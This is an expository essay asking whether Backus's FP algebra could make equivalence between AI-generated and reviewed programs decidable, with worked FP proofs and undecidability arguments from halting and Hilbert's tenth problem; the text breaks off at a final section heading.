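# Restricted programming languages and checkable AI-written code: does Backus's FP algebra make program equivalence decidable?

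## The proposal and what it means for two programs to be equal

Two programs are equivalent if they behave the same way on every input. Equivalence comes up in code review, where a second person reads a change before it enters a shared codebase. A reviewer might read one program closely and accept it, and then an AI code generator might deliver another program for the same job, which may or may not be faster. If a machine could prove the two equal, the earlier review would cover the new program too, and nobody would have to read it.

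General-purpose languages such as Python or C can express any computation, so no algorithm can always decide whether two programs written in one of them are equal. One proposal to avoid this limit is to have the AI write in a restricted language modeled on FP, a small language that John Backus offered as an alternative to conventional programming in his *1977 ACM Turing Award Lecture*. FP has only a few ways of combining programs into larger ones, and the hope is that this restriction allows an algorithm to decide equality.

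### The review burden

Such a check becomes more appealing as the volume of AI-written code grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer with the help of AI. The AI-authored share grew to about 90%. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

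The company coped mostly by letting more work bypass human review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a person also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed near half.

None of this caused a visible collapse in quality, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones declined slightly. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and they studied a single company with uncapped AI budgets and many new repositories. Careful human attention does not guarantee correct code either. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that between 14.8% and 24.4% of post-release fixes in major operating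 systems were incorrect. An AI reviewer's approval is also a fallible judgement, whereas a proof of equality would remove the need for judgement on the changes it covers.

### Four ways for two programs to be the same

Take a reviewed program of three lines, written in Python:

```python
def total(xs):
    doubled = [2 * x for x in xs]
    return sum(doubled)
```

It doubles every whole number in a list and adds up the results, so the list [3, 4] gives 14. The strictest comparison is identical text, and only a character-for-character copy passes it. Here is a generated program that fails:

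```python
def total(items):
    d = [2 * n for n in items]
    return sum(d)
```

The two versions of `total` differ only in their variable names. A normal form removes such differences. It is a standard shape into which fixed rules rewrite a program, with the aim that equal programs reach the same shape. For example, a rule that renames the variables to v1, v2 and v3 in order of appearance turns both versions of `total` into the same three lines. School algebra has a normal form for polynomials. Multiplying out, collecting terms and comparing the results shows whether (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are the same polynomial, and for polynomials in ordinary numbers this method never gives a wrong answer.

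Renaming does nothing for the next program:

```python
def total(xs):
    s = sum(xs)
    return 2 * s
```

Its normal form under the renaming rule differs from that of the reviewed program, but the two programs agree on every list of whole numbers, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) and the same holds for longer sums. They are equal in the full sense, meaning that they give the same result on every input and fail or run forever on the same inputs. Adding a rule that moves a common factor out of a sum would give them the same normal form. Some other pair of equal programs might then need another rule, and whether a finite set of rules can ever be enough depends on the language.

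The clause about failing matters, as a last version shows:

```python
def total(xs):
    first, rest = xs[0], xs[1:]
    return 2 * first + 2 * sum(rest)
```

Suppose the tests require an output of 14 for [3, 4] and 10 for [5]. Both this version and the reviewed program pass. On the empty list, the reviewed program returns 0, but this version crashes because there is no first element to fetch. The two programs are therefore equivalent modulo tests but not equal. Backus uses a single undefined value, ⊥, for the result of a computation that fails or never ends. Two FP programs are equal when they give the same value on every object, ⊥ included.

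*Partitioning Patches into Test-equivalence Classes for Scaling Program Repair* (Mechtaev and Tan, 2017) calls two programs test-equivalent for a given test if their results on it are indistinguishable. It uses this relation to group candidate bug fixes so that a repair tool has fewer tests to run. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) defines equivalence modulo tests for whole patches. Two patches are equivalent in this sense if running the repository's test suite gives identical pass and fail outcomes for both. This standard is loose, because two patches that fail the same test for unrelated reasons count as equivalent on that test.

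Ugare and Chandra also give a real example of two patches that look equivalent but behave differently. Both were meant to fix the two-digit display of years before 1000 in Django, a web framework written in Python. The first returns `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, which pads the year to four digits and keeps the last two. The second returns `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`, which pads the remainder after division by 100 to two digits. For the year 476 both appear to give 76, and a language model that reasoned without a set structure classified the patches as equivalent. But the file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date rather than a number, so the first patch crashes.

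Even with Python's built-in `format`, the expressions would disagree on negative numbers. For −5, the padding version gives 05 and the remainder version gives 95. This never arises in practice because Python's dates begin at year 1, but a checker that covers all integers would report a difference unless someone supplied that limit. Whether two programs are equal always depends on the set of inputs and the surrounding definitions.

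Full equivalence can also be the wrong requirement, because a bug fix is supposed to change behaviour somewhere. For this reason, Charalambous and colleagues distinguish it from two weaker relations. Partial equivalence requires agreement only on inputs where the old version finishes. Conditional equivalence requires it only where the old version already satisfied some stated property, so the fix can differ elsewhere. In their example, a function is meant to shrink a box by a fixed margin, but the old version leaves the height unchanged. The corrected function is not equivalent to the old one, though a caller that reads only the width gets the same answer from both. The proposal to restrict the language concerns full equivalence, the strongest of these relations.

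### Decidable, sound and complete

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. For example, an algorithm can decide whether two files contain the same text or whether two polynomials are equal.

A check for equality is sound if every pair of programs it declares equal is equal, and complete if it can show every equal pair to be equal. Neither property alone makes a check useful, because a check that declares every pair equal is complete and one that declares no pair equal is sound. Comparing text is sound, provided the names in both programs refer to the same definitions, but it is not complete, because it misses the renamed version of `total`. Running tests is complete, at least when chance and timing play no part, because equal programs then give equal test results. It is not sound, because it also accepts the version that crashes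 on the empty list.

For the reviewer, an unsound check is much worse than an incomplete one. An unsound check certifies a wrong program and lets it in. An incomplete check leaves some harmless programs for a human to read, which is a nuisance but no worse than the present situation. The checker that Charalambous and colleagues built for C programs trades completeness for soundness. On EqBench-C, a collection of program pairs labeled equal or unequal, it gave no false proof of equality on the pairs it decided, and it reported a difference wherever it could not prove equality. It also found nine pairs that the collection wrongly labels as equivalent.

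Sound and complete laws do not by themselves make equality decidable. A computer could search through all derivations from the laws and would eventually find one for any two equal programs. If the programs were unequal, the search might never stop, and the reviewer could not tell whether to keep waiting. Decidability also requires a way to confirm that two programs differ.

### Why no algorithm decides equality in general

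The obstacle is the halting problem: given a program and an input, will the program ever finish? Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case. Suppose a function `halts(p, i)` did. One could then write a program `contrary`, which takes the text of a program p, calls `halts(p, p)`, loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Applied to its own text, `contrary` would halt exactly if it did not halt, so `halts` cannot exist. Equality inherits the problem. For any program p and input i, consider

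```python
def square(n):
    p(i)
    return n * n
```

which runs p on i, throws the result away and then returns the square of n. This function is equal to the plain squaring function exactly if p finishes on i. An algorithm that decided equality would therefore decide halting. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. By Rice's theorem, every property of what programs compute is undecidable, unless it holds for all programs or for none.

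According to *On the Complexity of Equivalence of Specifications of Infinite Objects* (2012), there is also no complete proof system either for proving or for refuting that two terms of the lambda calculus are equivalent. The lambda calculus is the notation for functions on which functional programming languages are based, and two terms are equivalent here if no surrounding program can tell them apart. Running two ordinary programs cannot always refute their equivalence either. If one returns a value and the other runs forever, running the second for any finite time will not confirm the difference. If every program is certain to finish, trying inputs one after another eventually exposes any difference.

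These results rule out a single algorithm that decides equivalence for all pairs of programs, but many particular pairs can still be settled, as the versions of `total` showed. Ciobaca, Lucanu and colleagues (2016) built a sound proof system for full equivalence between programs in different languages, and used it to prove that two programs for the Collatz sequence are equal. The sequence halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Nobody has proved that every starting number reaches 1; ProofAtlas, a website for computer-checked mathematics, lists the full conjecture as open next to a partial result of September 2026. The equivalence proof needs to show that one program halts whenever the other does, which doesn't require establishing whether either of them halts.

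Successive versions of one program are often easier still. Godlin and Strichman's *Regression verification* gives three reasons: nobody has to write down what the program should do, the problem splits naturally into smaller parts, and in most practical cases a ready-made assumption about how the two versions correspond is enough to handle loops and recursive functions.

The proof above also requires a language in which `p(i)` can stand for any computation. It doesn't apply to a language too weak for that, though other arguments may.

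### The five premises

Backus chose FP's operators partly for the algebraic laws they obey, so that a programmer could transform programs much as a pupil transforms equations. He thought the algebra might "help provide a basis for automating some of that discipline" of proving programs correct, but he did not promise a decision procedure. The newer proposal goes further, to a machine that could settle every question of equality and be used to review AI-written code. This proposal needs five premises, and they can fail separately. For example, laws that can't decide equality in every case might still support a sound check that clears some programs, and even a perfect decision procedure wouldn't help a reviewer who has nothing to compare the new program with.

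1. A few fixed functional forms, meaning operators that build new programs from existing ones, give algebraic laws. One of Backus's laws, for example, equates two arrangements: computing h once and passing the result to both f and g, or computing f after h and g after h side by side.

2. Those laws decide equality. For any two programs in the language, a mechanical procedure based on the laws stops with the right answer, as multiplying out does for polynomials.

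3. A code model can be held to such a language and still be useful. It has to produce programs that stay within the permitted forms and also do the jobs people want done.

4. There is a reviewed program to match. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the estimated growth with AI use was 2.1-fold for feature pull requests per developer and 2.6-fold for bug fixes. Changes of both kinds normally alter behaviour on purpose, so the previous version of the code cannot serve as the match for all of it.

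5. Equality in the language carries over to the software that runs. Between a program on the page and its behaviour in use stand a compiler, libraries, the machine's own arithmetic and whatever else the program touches, and two programs that are equal under the language's definitions must remain so after passing through all of it.

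## Backus's FP and its algebra of programs

The first premise holds for FP itself. Backus chose functional forms that obey useful laws, which can be used to prove that some very different-looking programs are equal. But some of the laws hold only under certain conditions, and his longer proofs also need steps beyond the laws.

FP grew partly out of APL, Kenneth Iverson's array language. An APL program can add up or multiply whole arrays without a loop, and Backus acknowledged a great debt to Iverson for showing that this was possible. He counted three functional forms in APL: inner product, outer product and reduction, which combines all the elements of an array with one operation. He thought these were too few and sometimes hard to use. He also objected that they work only inside expressions, so an APL program still consists partly of assignments to variables. The version of FP in his lecture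 has eight functional forms and no assignments.

### The five parts of an FP system

An FP system consists of objects, functions, application, functional forms and definitions. Objects are the data, and each one is an atom, such as 7 or AB, a sequence of objects, such as ⟨A, ⟨1, 2⟩⟩, or the undefined value ⊥. The symbol φ stands for the empty sequence, and the atoms T and F stand for true and false. A sequence that contains ⊥ is itself ⊥.

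Functions turn one object into another, and f:x is the result of applying f to x. Every function takes one argument, so addition takes a pair, as in +:⟨3, 4⟩ = 7. Every function gives ⊥ when its argument is ⊥. Built-in functions include arithmetic, the identity function id, null, which tests for an empty sequence, and tl, which drops the first element of a sequence. The numerals 1, 2, 3 and so on are selectors that pick an element by position, so 2:⟨A, B, C⟩ = B.

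Functional forms build larger functions out of these. Backus gives eight:

| Form | Notation | Result on x | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | f∘g | f:(g:x), so g runs first | (1∘tl):⟨A, B, C⟩ = B |
| Construction | [f, g] | ⟨f:x, g:x⟩, and likewise for more functions | [+, ×]:⟨3, 4⟩ = ⟨7, 12⟩ |
| Condition | p → f; g | f:x if p:x is T, g:x if p:x is F, otherwise ⊥ | (null → 0̄; 1):⟨5, 6⟩ = 5 |
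| Constant | c̄ | c, unless x is ⊥ | 7̄:⟨A, B⟩ = 7 |
| Insert | /f | the elements of x combined by f, starting from the right | /+:⟨4, 5, 6⟩ = 15 |
| Apply-to-all | αf | f:y for every element y of x | α×:⟨⟨1, 6⟩, ⟨2, 5⟩⟩ = ⟨6, 10⟩ |
| Binary-to-unary | bu f c | f:⟨c, x⟩ | (bu + 1):5 = 6 |
| While | while p f | f repeated for as long as p gives T | (while (not∘null∘tl) tl):⟨A, B, C⟩ = ⟨C⟩ |

The bar distinguishes the constant function 1̄, which gives the number 1 on any input except ⊥, from the selector 1.

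Definitions give names to functions. A definition may refer to itself, as in this program for the last element of a sequence:

```
Def last ≡ null∘tl → 1; last∘tl
```

If the sequence has only one element, the program returns that element. Otherwise, it applies itself to everything after the first element. Given ⟨1, 2⟩, it applies itself to ⟨2⟩ and returns 2. FP is a small language, but this kind of recursion lets it express any computation.

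Programmers can add definitions to an FP system, but they cannot add functional forms, which are its ways of combining functions. Backus imposed this restriction because he thought that people who could invent new forms whenever they liked, as they can in the lambda calculus, would never become familiar with the few that suffice. He compared it to structured programming, which gives up many control statements so that programs have a simpler structure.

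### A program without variables

The inner product of two lists of numbers multiplies them position by position and adds up the results. In FP it takes one line:

```
Def IP ≡ (/+)∘(α×)∘trans
```

Composition runs from right to left. First trans, another ready-made function, turns rows into columns. Then α× multiplies each resulting pair, and /+ adds up the products. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 6, 5, 4 the steps are:

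```
start     ⟨⟨1, 2, 3⟩, ⟨6, 5, 4⟩⟩
trans     ⟨⟨1, 6⟩, ⟨2, 5⟩, ⟨3, 4⟩⟩
α×        ⟨6, 10, 12⟩
/+        +:⟨6, +:⟨10, 12⟩⟩ = +:⟨6, 22⟩ = 28
```

A conventional version sets a total to zero and loops over positions 1 to n, adding a[i] × b[i] each time. Backus complained that such a loop works only for arrays called a and b of length n, unless someone wraps it in a procedure, and that a reader has to run it mentally to understand it. The FP program doesn't name its inputs, and each of its three parts has its own meaning. Because the program consists only of functions joined by forms, an equation between two arrangements of forms is also an equation between programs.

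### The laws and their conditions

In the algebra, the letters f, g and h stand for arbitrary programs, and ≡ means that two programs are equal. Backus lists about two dozen laws, including these:

- [f, g]∘h ≡ [f∘h, g∘h]. A step that comes before a construction can move inside it.
- α(f∘g) ≡ αf∘αg. One pass over a sequence can do the work of two.
- h∘(p → f; g) ≡ p → h∘f; h∘g. A step that follows a choice can move into both branches.
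- (p → f; g)∘h ≡ p∘h → f∘h; g∘h. A step that precedes a choice can move into the test and both branches.
- 1∘[f, g] ≡ f, wherever g is defined. A result that nobody uses can go.

Most of them are easy to prove. For the first, we can apply the left side to any object x. By the definition of composition, the result is [f, g]:(h:x), which equals ⟨f:(h:x), g:(h:x)⟩ by the definition of construction. Applying the right side to x gives the same result.

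The last law needs its condition because of ⊥. Suppose f is id and g is tl, and 1∘[id, tl] is applied to the atom A. An atom has no tail, so tl:A is ⊥. A sequence containing ⊥ is itself ⊥, so the whole expression gives ⊥, while id:A gives A. Constants have the same problem, since c̄∘g equals c̄ only where g is defined. A tool that simplified programs with these laws would first have to show that the discarded part always finishes with a value.

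Backus considered changing the rule for sequences so that ⟨A, ⊥⟩ would keep the element A. He saw that this would strengthen the selector law but break another law, [f, (p → g; h)] ≡ p → [f, g]; [f, h]. If p returned ⊥, the left side would be a sequence with ⊥ as its second element, while the right side would be ⊥.

The laws are also mostly about the forms, and they leave out arithmetic. In FP, the earlier program `total` is /+∘α(bu × 2), and the version that adds before doubling is (bu × 2)∘/+. These programs are equal, but the laws on Backus's list are not enough to prove it. All of those laws would still hold if × meant subtraction, and then the two programs would give 2 and 0 on ⟨1, 1⟩. The proof needs an extra law, (bu × 2)∘+ ≡ +∘α(bu × 2), and an induction over the length of the list. Backus did not regard his list as exhaustive, so adding such a law is in the spirit of the algebra,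 but somebody has to recognize that it is needed.

### Proving two programs equal

Some proofs consist of nothing but rewriting. Backus's IBM colleague Williams, in *Notes on the FP Style of Functional Programming*, defines the length of a sequence as /+∘α1̄, which replaces every element by 1 and adds up the ones. He then proves that putting an element at the front of a sequence increases its length by one. The function apndl does the putting, a supplies the element and b the sequence:

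```
length∘apndl∘[a, b]
≡ /+∘α1̄∘apndl∘[a, b]        definition of length
≡ /+∘apndl∘[1̄∘a, α1̄∘b]      α1̄ moves inside
≡ /+∘apndl∘[1̄, α1̄∘b]        wherever a is defined
≡ +∘[1̄, /+∘α1̄∘b]            the first term leaves the sum
≡ +∘[1̄, length∘b]           definition of length
```

A machine could check this by matching each step against a law. The fourth step depends on a detail of insert. If b gives the empty sequence, the line above is 1 and the new line is +:⟨1, /+:φ⟩, so /+:φ has to be 0. An April preprint of Backus's lecture, *Can Programming be Liberated from the von Neumann Style?* (Backus 1978), gave insert no value on the empty sequence. The version published in August has a rule that makes /+:φ equal to 0.

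Backus's own main example is matrix multiplication. His program takes a pair of matrices, each given as a sequence of rows:

```
Def MM ≡ (ααIP)∘(αdistl)∘distr∘[1, trans∘2]
```

For the matrices ⟨⟨1, 2⟩, ⟨3, 4⟩⟩ and ⟨⟨5, 6⟩, ⟨7, 8⟩⟩, the construction on the right keeps the first matrix and transposes the second, which gives its columns ⟨5, 7⟩ and ⟨6, 8⟩. Then distr pairs each row of the first matrix with the full set of columns, and αdistl pairs each row with each individual column. ααIP then computes the inner product of each pair and gives ⟨⟨19, 22⟩, ⟨43, 50⟩⟩.

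The same job can be done recursively, one row at a time. Backus sets aside the transposition, which both programs share, and calls the rest of his program MM′. He shows that on every pair MM′ is equal to

```
R ≡ null∘1 → φ̄; apndl∘[αIP∘distl∘[1∘1, 2], MM′∘[tl∘1, 2]]
```

If the first matrix has no rows, R returns the empty sequence. Otherwise, R multiplies the first row by every column and puts the resulting row in front of the result of applying MM′ to the remaining rows.

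The proof has two cases. If the first matrix is empty, R gives φ by definition. So does MM′, because distr gives φ when there are no rows and apply-to-all maps φ to φ. If the matrix is not empty, write f for αIP∘distl, g for [1∘1, 2] and h for distr∘[tl∘1, 2]. The second branch of R then has the form apndl∘[f∘g, αf∘h], which one of the laws turns into αf∘apndl∘[g, h]. Another law reduces apndl∘[g, h] to distr, since pairing the first row with the columns and then doing the same for the other rows pairs every row with the columns. The result is αf∘distr, which is MM′.

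Backus proves only the second case by rewriting. He proves the first by looking up what the functions do to φ, and he himself decided to treat the empty matrix separately. He also proves the two laws used in the second case by checking each kind of input (atoms, empty sequences and longer sequences). Machines can do case analysis too, but they need a way to find the right cases, and the laws do not provide one.

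A small gap remains because R still calls MM′, whereas a recursive program would call itself. Williams notes that if a program satisfies the equation of a recursive one, the two are guaranteed to agree only where the recursive one is defined. That is enough here because each call handles one row fewer, so the recursion always ends.

### Expanding recursive programs

Recursion is awkward for an algebra of this kind. In an equation such as f ≡ p → q; h∘f∘k, the unknown program f appears on both sides, so replacing f by its definition produces another f. Such an equation can also have several solutions. The program computes the least one, which is ⊥ wherever the recursion never ends.

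Backus's linear expansion theorem replaces some recursive programs by an infinite list of cases in which f no longer appears. Williams gives a compact version that Backus proved in 1979. Suppose that f ≡ p → q; Hf, where H stands for everything that the definition does to f. H must leave the everywhere-undefined program undefined, and it must be linear. This means that there is an operation Hₜ on tests such that, for all a, b and c,

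```
H(a → b; c) ≡ Hₜa → Hb; Hc
```

In other words, H can move inside a choice. Then

```
f ≡ p → q;  Hₜp → Hq;  Hₜ²p → H²q;  ...
```

To find f:x, one tries the tests in order and takes the value paired with the first test that gives T. If a test fails before that, or if no test gives T, the result is ⊥.

For the equation f ≡ p → q; h∘f∘k, the two laws about choices show that H is linear, and Hₜp turns out to be p∘k. The expansion is therefore

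```
f ≡ p → q;  p∘k → h∘q∘k;  p∘k² → h²∘q∘k²;  ...
```

where k² means k∘k. The program applies k until p holds, then applies q once, and then applies h as many times as it applied k. With a similar theorem, Backus proves that his recursive factorial program computes n! for every whole number n from 0 upwards and is undefined on everything else.

He also uses expansions to prove two iterative programs equal, an example due to J. H. Morris. In FP they are

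```
f ≡ p∘1 → 2; h∘f∘[k∘1, 2]
g ≡ p∘1 → 2; g∘[k∘1, h∘2]
```

and in Python they would look like this:

```python
def f(a, b):
    return b if p(a) else h(f(k(a), b))

def g(a, b):
    return b if p(a) else g(k(a), h(b))
```

Both programs keep applying k to a until p holds. The first applies h to the result as each recursive call returns, while the second applies h to b each time it applies k to a. If p tests for zero, k subtracts 1 and h adds 1, both programs add a and b.

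Apart from the conditions that ⊥ imposes, both programs expand to the test p∘kⁿ∘1 and the value hⁿ∘2 at step n. The test in g's expansion is p∘1∘[kⁿ∘1, hⁿ∘2], which the selector law reduces to p∘kⁿ∘1 only where hⁿ∘2 is defined. To deal with the exceptions, Backus supposes that the two programs differ on some x. Their tests must then differ at some first step n, which can happen only if hⁿ∘2 gives ⊥ on x. Since h gives ⊥ on ⊥, every later value is also ⊥. Both programs therefore give ⊥ on x, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. Here Backus reasons about a hypothetical input rather than rewriting either program.

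The example also shows that FP's notion of equality does not distinguish an error from an endless loop. Suppose a is −1 and b is text, to which h cannot add 1. Then g fails at the first step, while f keeps counting down from −1 and never uses b. In FP both outcomes are ⊥, but the difference may matter a great deal to someone reviewing a web server.

Sometimes an expansion simplifies to a short program. Williams takes a problem from a 1976 book by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, which is to find the position between 1 and N at which a function has its largest value. The obvious loop starts at N, works downwards and remembers the best position so far. Williams translates it into a recursive FP program and expands it. The expansion pairs every test with the same program, so he can drop the infinite list of cases. The remaining program lists the numbers from N down to 1 and uses insert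 to select the position with the largest function value. The derivation uses a general theorem about repeated constructions, which he proves by induction.

The theorem covers only linear equations, roughly those in which f is not applied to a result of f. Backus works through one program outside this class, f ≡ p → id; f∘f∘h, but he has to supply the expansion himself and then check that it fits. He leaves open whether such equations have simple expansions in general.

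### What Backus claimed

Backus was far more cautious about the algebra than about the faults of conventional languages. He called the algebra the work of an amateur. Proving a program correct in the 1970s took fairly heavy mathematics, and he wanted a method that the average programmer could use with a few simple laws and one or two theorems, without learning the theory underneath. He wrote that people could "often" understand and prove the behaviour of FP programs by applying such laws mechanically.

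Backus promised no decision procedure. His chapter on the algebra ends with a list of open problems, including finding rules that make expansions unique. Such rules would give functions what he called canonical forms, or normal forms. Without them, the same function may have two different expansions, so a difference between expansions doesn't prove that the functions differ. Even with unique expansions, a machine couldn't decide whether two recursive programs are equivalent by comparing their expansions term by term, because those expansions are infinite. Backus also listed the problem of finding algorithms to produce and analyse expansions. He thought that FP needed some form of memory between runs to be practically useful.

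### Objections and later history

Dijkstra, who was developing logic-based methods for proving programs correct, thought even this was too much. In *A review of the 1977 Turing Award Lecture by John Backus*, Dijkstra (1978) called the work a valid research effort that suffers from "aggressive overselling of its significance". He pointed out that [1, trans∘2] passes both matrices to both of its parts and each part discards one, so a naive implementation would copy large matrices unnecessarily. He saw no clear gain in writing proofs in the programming language itself, and he found the proofs repetitive. McJones reports in *History of John Backus's functional programming project* that the two men then exchanged letters, in which Dijkstra described his review as a "political pamphlet". He apparently meant it to defend his own field against what he took to be an attack. Dana Scott and Robin Milner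 were friendlier, but they also found technical problems and advised Backus to build on a typed lambda calculus instead.

In June 1978, John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, wrote down his objections in *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (McCarthy, 1978). He noted that the inner product made no sense for vectors of length zero, which was true of the April preprint but not of the August version. Whether his remark led to the change is unknown. He liked the goal of an algebra but thought that some statements about programs need more logic than identities can provide, and the case analysis in the matrix proof supports this view. He also predicted that programs without variables would be obscure, and asked how one would write (x² + 2x + 3)(x² + 4). One answer is ×∘[+∘[+∘[×∘[id, id], bu × 2], 3̄], +∘[×∘[id, id], 4̄]], which somewhat supports his prediction.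 Backus seems not to have answered him directly, but he later made a partial concession. McJones reports that by 1981 Backus had introduced definitions with named parts, so that a programmer could write f∘[x, [y, z]] = [[x, y], [x, z]] instead of f = [[1, 1∘2], [1, 2∘2]].

The IBM project began around 1969 and continued for some years after Backus retired in 1991. Its next language, FP84, had infinite sequences and let programmers define their own functional forms. FP84's successor, FL, eventually added lambda expressions, which Backus had excluded from FP for the sake of discipline. McJones, who worked on the project in the 1970s, concludes that Backus and his colleagues made limited progress with the algebra. Rewriting programs using algebraic laws helped the FL compiler optimise them, but the optimisations remained complicated. Many programmers also found the style hard to master.

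## Why the laws of FP do not decide equality

Backus's laws can prove many pairs of programs equal, but the second premise requires a procedure that stops with the right answer for every pair. FP as Backus defined it has no such procedure, for two independent reasons. Its programs can loop forever, so deciding equality would require solving the halting problem. They can also multiply whole numbers of any size, which makes equality undecidable even among programs that always finish.

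### A Turing machine written in FP

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's minimal model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of states. A rule for each combination of state and scanned symbol gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next state. Turing machines can carry out any computation that a Python program can, so the halting problem is undecidable for them too.

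In FP, a sequence of four elements is enough to describe a machine at any moment: its state, the symbols to the left of the head (nearest first), the symbol under the head, and the symbols to the right (nearest first). Take a machine with a working state A, a halting state H and two symbols, X and B, where B stands for a blank cell. It moves right past every X, and at the first blank it writes an X and halts. Its rules become these definitions:

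```
Def right   ≡ [1, apndl∘[3, 2], (null∘4 → B̄; 1∘4), (null∘4 → φ̄; tl∘4)]
Def step    ≡ eq∘[3, X̄] → right; [H̄, 2, X̄, 4]
Def running ≡ not∘eq∘[1, H̄]
```

Here 3 fetches the scanned symbol, and eq tests whether two objects are the same. The function right moves the head by one cell. It puts the scanned symbol at the front of the left-hand part and takes the next symbol from the right-hand part, or a blank if nothing is left there. On a tape with two X's, the machine goes through these stages:

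```
start     ⟨A, φ, X, ⟨X⟩⟩
step      ⟨A, ⟨X⟩, X, φ⟩
step      ⟨A, ⟨X, X⟩, B, φ⟩
step      ⟨H, ⟨X, X⟩, X, φ⟩
```

A machine with more states needs more conditions nested inside step, one for each combination of state and symbol, and a mirror image of right for moving left. It needs no further functional forms. If c is the starting sequence, the whole computation is

```
Def run ≡ (while running step)∘c̄
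```

Because of the constant c̄, run ignores its input and always starts the machine from c. If the machine halts, run returns the final sequence on every object except ⊥. If the machine never halts, run gives ⊥ on everything, so it equals ⊥̄, the function that is undefined everywhere. An algorithm that decided equality in FP could compare run with ⊥̄ and so decide whether any given machine halts, which is impossible.

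Removing `while` from the language does not make equality decidable as long as definitions may refer to themselves, because `Def loop ≡ running → loop∘step; id` computes the same function as `while running step`.

The same program shows that no algorithm can always check the conditions on Backus's laws. T̄∘f equals T̄ only where f is defined, so when f is run, the two sides are equal exactly if the machine halts.

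The definitions above use only a small part of FP, and Statman (2018), in *Minimal Bacus FP is Turing Complete*, shows that an even smaller part can simulate any Turing machine. He starts with a Cartesian monoid, an algebraic structure consisting of functions with composition, an identity, a way of pairing two functions, and two selectors that take a pair apart. He then adds fixed points, which are solutions to equations that define a function in terms of itself. The Turing machine's transitions correspond to fixed points, and its computations correspond to rewriting an expression until it reaches normal form.

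Statman seems to misread Backus when he presents the result as a correction and says Backus "did not believe that basic FP was powerful enough". The sentence he relies on begins "If the set of primitive functions and functional forms is weak", and a system with a weak set may indeed fail to express every computable function. But Backus was describing a family of languages with different built-in functions and forms. Shortly afterwards he compares two FP systems, supposing that both can express all computable functions, so he evidently thought that some could. Statman's theorem matters here because it implies that anyone who wanted to make equality decidable by trimming FP would have to remove recursion, which makes even a very small set of operations too powerful.

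### Equality without loops

If the language has no while and no recursive definitions, every program finishes and the halting problem does not arise. Equality is still undecidable, because of a result about polynomials.

In 1900, David Hilbert posed his tenth problem, which was to find a procedure that tells whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. There is also no such procedure for solutions in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and this version of the result applies directly to FP.

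Take the polynomial x² − 2y² − 7. The following programs turn the question of whether it has a root, meaning values of x and y that make it zero, into a question about equality:

```
Def sq ≡ ×∘[id, id]
Def p  ≡ −∘[sq∘1, +∘[×∘[2̄, sq∘2], 7̄]]
Def f  ≡ eq0∘p∘[length∘1, length∘2]
Def g  ≡ f → F̄; F̄
```

The program f expects two lists. It uses their lengths as x and y, computes the polynomial and tests whether the result is 0. Using lengths ensures that x and y are natural numbers, whereas FP's own numbers include fractions such as 1.5. The program g runs f and then returns F whichever answer f gave. If f fails, g fails too, which is why g can't simply be the constant F̄. On four sample inputs the programs behave as follows:

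| Input | Lengths | x² − 2y² − 7 | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨φ, φ⟩ | 0 and 0 | −7 | F | F |
| ⟨⟨A, A, A⟩, φ⟩ | 3 and 0 | 2 | F | F |
| ⟨⟨A, A, A⟩, ⟨A⟩⟩ | 3 and 1 | 0 | T | F |
| ⟨5, φ⟩ | 5 has no length | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |

The third input separates the programs, because x = 3 and y = 1 is a root. They are not equal.

If we replace the 7 with 3, a root would need x² = 2y² + 3. The right-hand side is odd, so x would have to be odd, and the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. But 2y² leaves remainder 0 or 2, so 2y² + 3 leaves 3 or 5. There is therefore no root, so f never returns T and the two programs are equal. The proof depends on a fact about remainders that none of Backus's laws supplies.

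The construction works for any polynomial p in n variables, with f ≡ eq0∘p∘[length∘1, …, length∘n] and g as before. If the first n elements of the input are all lists, g returns F, while f returns T if their lengths are a root of p and F otherwise. On all other inputs both programs give ⊥. So f ≡ g exactly when p has no root in the natural numbers, and an algorithm for equality would decide whether any given polynomial has such a root, which Matiyasevich's theorem shows is impossible.

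Tests can miss the difference between such pairs. The polynomial x² − 60(y + 1)² − 1 has a root at x = 31 and y = 3, so ordinary testing might well find the difference between f and g. If 61 replaces 60, the smallest root is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,979. The two programs then differ only on inputs whose first list has more than 1.7 billion elements.

A reviewer who cares only about lists of up to 1,000 elements can have a computer quickly try all 1,002,001 pairs of lengths. This check is legitimate, but it doesn't prove that two programs are equal. It would pass the pair with 61, which is correct for short lists, but it doesn't cover longer ones. It is feasible only because f ignores the lists' contents. A program whose result depends on 1,000 numbers has far too many possible inputs to try.

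The polynomial programs use four functional forms: composition, construction, condition and constant. According to McJones, Backus argued in 1979 that functional programs owed much of their power to the algebra connecting these four. Reducing a language to this core therefore doesn't by itself make equality decidable. The undecidability comes from the built-in functions, especially multiplication combined with addition on numbers of unlimited size. The proposal to restrict AI-generated code to a few program-forming operators does not account for this, because it limits how programs are combined but leaves the built-in functions unrestricted.

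Matiyasevich's theorem also explains why removing loops does not make equality decidable. For every Turing machine, one can compute a polynomial that has a root in the natural numbers exactly when the machine halts. The machine's potentially endless loop is replaced by a search through the possible inputs to f. Although every run of f ends, a claim of equality covers infinitely many runs.

### Why more laws cannot close the gap

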